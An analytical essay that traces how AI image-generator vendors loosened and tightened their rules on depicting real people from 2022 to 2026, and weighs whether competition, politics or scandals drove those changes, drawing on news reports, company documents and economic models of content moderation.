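The table lists the main changes described so far. The fourth column gives a rival's earlier step in the same direction on a similar feature. Launching a looser product counts as a step.

| Date | Move | Direction | Similar earlier move by a rival | Time lag | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | OpenAI blocks public figures and face uploads | Tighter | None | – | Preventing deepfakes |
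| September 2022 | OpenAI allows face uploads again | Looser | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | 4 weeks | Users' requests, stronger filters |
| November 2022 | Stability AI's new version draws fewer celebrities | Tighter in effect | OpenAI blocks public figures | 5 months | New text encoder |
| December 2022 | Stability AI softens its training filter | Looser | None | – | Users' complaints |
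| March 2023 | Midjourney blocks the word "arrested" | Tighter | None | – | None known |
| October 2023 | OpenAI enforces its ban more firmly in DALL·E 3 | Tighter | None | – | Disinformation, consent |
| February 2024 | Google stops drawing people | Tighter | None | – | Inaccurate historical pictures |
| August 2024 | Google draws people again, but not identifiable ones | Partly looser | xAI adds images to Grok | Under a month | New safeguards |
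| By August 2024 | Midjourney blocks Biden and Trump | Tighter | OpenAI enforces its ban more firmly | 10 months | US election |
| March 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw public figures | Looser | xAI adds images to Grok | 7 months | More precise controls, user freedom |
| May 2025 | Civitai removes real-person content | Tighter | None | – | Payment firms, new laws |
| October 2025 | OpenAI strengthens Sora's likeness safeguards | Tighter | None | – | Complaints about King and Cranston videos |
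| October–November 2025 | Google's Gemini starts drawing politicians by name | Looser | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw public figures | 7 months | None given |
| January 2026 | X stops Grok undressing real people | Tighter | None | – | Stopping sexualised edits |
| March 2026 | OpenAI lets Sora users upload photographs of others | Looser | xAI launches Grok Imagine | 8 months | Stronger safeguards, creative expression |
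| April 2026 | Google lets Gemini use faces from Google Photos | Looser in practice | None | – | Personalised pictures |
| July 2026 | Meta lets users tag Instagram accounts | Looser | Google lets Gemini use faces from Google Photos | 3 months | A creative tool |
| July 2026 | Meta withdraws tagging | Tighter | None | – | Public feedback |

Six of the eight relaxations came a few weeks to eight months after a similar step by a rival. Only two of the ten tightenings followed a rival's tightening, and both had another obvious cause. At first sight this fits direct pressure, since vendors seem to copy each other's relaxations but not their tightenings.

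However, rivals loosened their rules so often that this timing is weak evidence. At least six of the ten tightenings also came within eight months of a rival relaxing a rule or launching a looser product. For example, Midjourney blocked the word "arrested" three months after Stability AI softened a filter, but the softened filter is not a plausible cause. The counts also give a blocked word as much weight as the end of OpenAI's ban on public figures, which affected far more pictures.

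OpenAI's behaviour is the hardest to explain by direct pressure from competitors. It kept its ban on depicting public figures for 31 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, while Midjourney built a profitable business that let users depict most politicians. If a looser rival were enough, OpenAI should have relaxed its ban by 2023, but it strengthened its enforcement that year.

OpenAI then relaxed its rules seven months after xAI entered the market. Grok was a chatbot, like ChatGPT, so it may have been a closer rival than Stable Diffusion, but it was far less popular. American politics had also changed in those seven months, and The Decoder described pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, noted that the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had asked AI companies for any correspondence in which the Biden administration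 might have pushed them to censor their products. The commentary appeared two weeks after OpenAI's change, so the request is better evidence of the political climate than of a cause.

The political explanation also fits OpenAI's broader behaviour. UTS noted that in the month before the release, OpenAI revised the document that sets out how its models should behave, encouraging them to engage more with controversial topics. Since OpenAI relaxed its rules on controversial topics and on images at about the same time, it was probably responding to something more general than one rival's image generator.

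Google's August 2024 decision to let Gemini generate images of people again is a useful test because xAI had just launched its image features. VentureBeat reported a flood of controversial content on X and said Google's caution was frustrating some users. Google still promised to prevent "photorealistic, identifiable individuals", according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. It did not match xAI's looser rules when the difference was most visible, and Gemini did not start drawing politicians by name until about 14 months later.

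### Vendors that reversed or stayed strict

xAI, Meta and Civitai all tightened because of outside objections, and none was following a rival. Incidents and payment pressure explain these moves much better than competition does. Meta needed only three days. According to Quartz, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the tagging feature "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment".

X restricted Grok's image generation in stages. When it put Grok's image requests behind a paywall, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for users without a subscription. Since X gave up as little of the feature as possible at first, it presumably saw some commercial value in keeping the rest.

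Rivals didn't copy these reversals. In the months after X's retreat, OpenAI began accepting photographs of other people in Sora, and Google connected its generator to users' photo libraries. But X was mostly moving towards its rivals, since OpenAI and Google already banned sexual pictures of real people. xAI's looser approach had not led those two vendors to loosen their written rules. On sexual images, the market looked more like the divided outcome in the illustration, with one loose vendor and several strict ones, until the scandal made loose rules much more damaging to the vendor.

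Adobe's stock library, Amazon's generators and Sora's opt-in rule for living people also stayed strict while others loosened. Adobe and Amazon fit the competitive explanation if only vendors that would lose customers by refusing requests face pressure to relax. Sora fits less well, because OpenAI offered the app to consumers and wanted it to spread quickly.

### What executives and documents reveal about motive

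Memos and former employees can sometimes show what a company was thinking, which timing can't. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came closest to linking competition with filters. In an internal memo of February 2025, reported by The Verge, he wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that Google's AI products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". He argued that Google had to trust its users and "can't keep building nanny products".

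Gemini began drawing politicians by name about eight months later. Brin's memo shows that one of Google's most powerful people saw filters as a competitive disadvantage. But he was complaining about Google's AI products in general, so the memo doesn't prove that he wanted looser rules on real people.

Google had also had a costly failure recently. In March 2024 Brin admitted that the company "definitely messed up" Gemini's pictures of historical figures. According to Fortune (2024), the affair prompted a $90 billion selloff in its parent company's shares, after a largely right-wing backlash. If Google's leaders drew any lesson about filters, it may have been that cautious adjustments can cause scandals too.

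There is much more direct evidence about xAI. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees. It found that Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. As part of this push, xAI rolled back its limits on sexual material. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities.

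Some of the changes happened in training. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, a person working on the image generator had been told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment, and several of the sources were anonymous, but the account is specific and fits what Grok later produced for users in public.

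xAI's motive was commercial, but no looser rival pushed it. Its main rivals were stricter and more popular. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, which the newspaper described as a sore spot for Musk. xAI loosened its rules to stand out, like the vendor in the illustration that relaxes first to gain the extra 4.

David Evan Harris, who left a job in responsible AI at Meta in 2023, applied this explanation to the whole industry. He told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but were now relaxing those limits because they had to show user growth and products people would pay for. Harris is an informed outsider, and he offered no documents from OpenAI or Google to support his reading.

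In October 2025, facing competition, OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange", according to a New York Times report summarised by Gizmodo. They said that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some limits on the chatbot, including by allowing "erotica for verified adults".

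On 1 December, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 models, Sam Altman declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to broaden the range of questions ChatGPT could answer. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen" and described the image generator OpenAI launched on 16 December as an attempt to match the buzz around Google's Nano Banana.

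When competition was most intense, OpenAI loosened its rules on text and rushed out a better image generator. It didn't announce looser rules on real people with that generator, and it had tightened those rules for Sora in October. It relaxed Sora's rule on uploads in March 2026, after the code red's planned eight weeks had passed. Competition clearly affected OpenAI's content rules, but its effect on the rules about likeness is much harder to see.

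### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, three weeks after it let ChatGPT draw public figures, OpenAI changed one of its safety policies to account for competitors. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, and critics of looser image rules could easily cite it as proof that OpenAI lowers its standards to match its rivals.

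The clause doesn't cover likeness, though. The framework deals with severe harms and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. In the same update, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuading people from the framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

OpenAI also attached conditions. Before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than anything OpenAI has promised for pictures of real people. If they had applied to the March 2025 change, OpenAI would have had to disclose whether it was responding to a rival.

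The clause is therefore weak evidence about likeness rules. It shows that OpenAI, at least in principle, considers a rival's lower standards a legitimate reason to reconsider its own.

### Did permissive launches bring in users?

One vendor's looser rules put direct pressure on other vendors only if those vendors believe that loose rules attract users. The March 2025 launch of ChatGPT's new image feature would have encouraged that belief. Altman reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour, compared with the five days it took to reach its first million (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*). The Decoder reported that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about the first week. Weekly active users rose 5% from the week before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *11% surge in ChatGPT downloads as new AI art feature captivates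 users*.

But the craze was for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and had little to do with permission to depict politicians. The new generator was also much better than DALL·E. OpenAI changed the rule and the product on the same day, so we can't tell from the growth figures how much each contributed.

Google's growth is more informative. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Google released Nano Banana in August, and Digital Camera World found that Gemini at first still refused to draw Donald Trump by name. Google therefore gained many of these users while it was stricter than OpenAI about public figures. But it did let people upload faces, which probably mattered far more to most of them.

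Grok's downloads grew while it had the loosest rules and the worst publicity. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same part of December. Musk boasted that Grok was reaching first place in the app store "in one country after another". Some people may have downloaded it for the undressing feature and others out of curiosity about the scandal. Musk was also promoting a new model, and X announced its limits before the period ended.

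The growth figures suggest that a better generator can attract huge numbers of users without looser rules on famous people. But executives see the same muddled figures as everyone else, so if a rival improves its product and relaxes its rules on the same day, a worried company may copy both.

### Research on competition and content rules

Economists have studied a similar problem in social media, where platforms decide how much unpleasant material to remove. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, modelled two similar platforms that live on advertising. Each user joins one platform, while advertisers can use both. Three quantities matter:

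- φ is how much users like unsafe content, and is negative if they dislike it.
- λ is the damage to an advertiser's reputation from appearing beside it.
- γ is how much each advertisement annoys users.

Fiercer competition for users loosens moderation if φ, users' taste for unsafe content, is above −λγ/2, and tightens it if φ is below. If λ is 2 and γ is 0.5, the threshold is −0.5. Competition then loosens the rules even when users mildly dislike unsafe content, as at φ = −0.3, and tightens them only when users dislike it more strongly, as at φ = −0.8. Mild dislike isn't enough to tighten the rules because a cleaner platform attracts more advertisers, and users also dislike ads.

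For image generators, this result favours looser rules. Someone who asks for a picture wants that picture, so φ is positive for the requests a filter would block. The model omits people who are harmed but are not customers, such as a classmate shown in a fake photograph.

Real platforms have lost business both after tightening their rules and when they were expected to loosen them. Madio and Quinn note that the blogging site Tumblr lost nearly 30% of its traffic after banning pornography in late 2018, and that luxury brands paused their advertising on Twitter or left the site when Musk bought it in 2022, because they expected him to loosen its rules.

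*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) adds that ad-funded platforms moderate more when users care much more about reading than about posting, and contrasts YouTube, where most people watch, with Parler, where users seemed to care more about posting. A generator inside a private chat is mostly for making things, so by this reasoning it would have loose rules, while an app with a public feed would have strict ones. Sora fits this pattern, since its app had a stricter rule than ChatGPT, but X doesn't, because Grok posted its worst pictures in public threads.

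A popular vendor may be able to keep strict rules if its users have other reasons to stay. Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, modelled competition between a popular platform that limits how often a news source may lie and a rival that sets no limit. The source can leave and take some followers with it.

Suppose the source wants people to believe a claim that is true 20% of the time. With one plausible choice of the remaining numbers, the source would like to lie in 37.5% of the cases where the claim is false, which is as often as it can without losing its audience's trust. What the popular platform can enforce depends on how many people the source could persuade on the rival platform, as a share of those its posts reach on the popular one:

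| Share the source could persuade on the looser rival | Strictest rule that keeps the source |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | No lying at all |
| 40% | Lying in at most 25% of cases |
| 50% or more | No rule works, because the source would leave |

People stay on a platform mainly because their friends are there. An image generator without a feed lacks that advantage, so its users can leave more easily. On the other hand, Sasaki and Langbort point out that a dominant platform can be as strict as it likes if people use several platforms and keep enough time for each. A ChatGPT user who can't get a picture of a senator may make it in another app and return to ChatGPT for everything else. The only strict vendor would then lose much less than the 4 in the illustration.

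Rules can also help a weaker newcomer. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) describes how Parler, Bluesky and other new platforms tried to win over Twitter's users by offering different rules. In its model, a platform that personalises content less well than a rival can still beat it by choosing its moderation policy well. xAI followed a similar strategy by offering a less popular chatbot with fewer restrictions.

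Some legal scholars expect competition to improve moderation. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that competing generative AI companies will have stronger incentives to give users what they want, including effective moderation. Nikolas Guggenberger made a related case about social media on Columbia Law School's blog in 2023, blaming failures of moderation on the market power of a few corporations. This argument works best when the people who need protection are also customers, as with Meta's tagging feature, where the people at risk were Instagram users whom Meta had strong reason not to annoy. It is weaker when a generator is used to make a fake nude of a woman who has never used it.

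### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when safety slows them down. They paired 338 participants. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

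Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about equally often, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. Contrary to their other prediction, people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The researchers found both patterns after their planned tests failed, so the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment.

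The result supports direct pressure only by analogy. The players decided alone in seconds, while a vendor has lawyers, a board and months to think. The players also risked a setback of their own, whereas a deepfake mostly harms someone outside the company, so a vendor may have less reason to be careful.

### Racing down or getting stuck

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how such a race could work among companies. Each would invest less in responsible development because speed matters more when others are racing, and the race could continue until winning was barely worth it. This assumes that responsible development slows a company down. Likeness filters affect a company more through refused requests than through delay, and it can add or remove them after a release, so a vendor can reverse a relaxation far more easily than it can fix a rushed model.

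Governments face a similar problem when they compete for trade. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites research on whether this competition lowered labour and pollution standards, including an article whose title contrasts racing to the bottom with being "stuck at the bottom". Generator vendors might not keep undercutting each other, but once several have relaxed their rules, none may want to be the first to tighten them. In the illustration, two permissive vendors earn 8 each and would earn 10 each if they returned to strict rules together, but one that returned alone would earn only 6.

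OpenAI and Google have not announced a return to their old bans on depicting public figures. This fits the idea that vendors cannot easily tighten their rules once they have loosened them, although the two companies may simply prefer the new rules. Law can also make vendors compete to improve their safeguards. Under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, one vendor's better filter can become the standard that its rivals have to meet.

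### Erosion, or correction of rules that were too strict?

Critics see the relaxations as a decline in standards. UTS called the March 2025 release part of "an obvious shift in attitude towards content moderation" and warned that an easier-to-use, more powerful and less censored tool would worsen fears about deepfakes. After the Meta affair, the charity Privacy International said AI companies treat people's images "as raw material to be exploited", according to Quartz.

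Defenders of the looser rules think the old ones were too strict. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang quoted Altman, who called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom".

In *Critical Usability Failure*, the user who complained that Gemini wouldn't draw the shadow of a king losing his crown similarly accused Google of confusing the pen with the author. The refusal sounds absurd, but the comparison is weak. Unlike a pen, an image generator does almost all the work of producing a convincing face, and the user may have typed only a name.

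We can test the two views by looking at which rules each vendor loosened. If vendors were correcting excessive caution, we would expect them to have relaxed rules that blocked many harmless requests and kept or strengthened rules against the worst harms. OpenAI's March 2025 release mostly fits, because it allowed pictures of adult public figures but refused all edits to photographs of children. xAI's 2025 decisions don't fit, because few people had a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. Meta's tagging feature wasn't a correction either, since users could already upload photographs of friends who had agreed.

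It is harder to tell whether Google was following other vendors, because it gave no reason when Gemini began drawing politicians by name. The change made Gemini more useful to both satirists and hoaxers.

Competition might push a company to fix a rule that was too strict, such as one that had blocked history teachers for years. So proving that competition caused a change wouldn't prove that the change was bad. Critics would also have to show that the looser rule led to more harmful pictures, and defenders would have to show that it mostly helped people with harmless requests.
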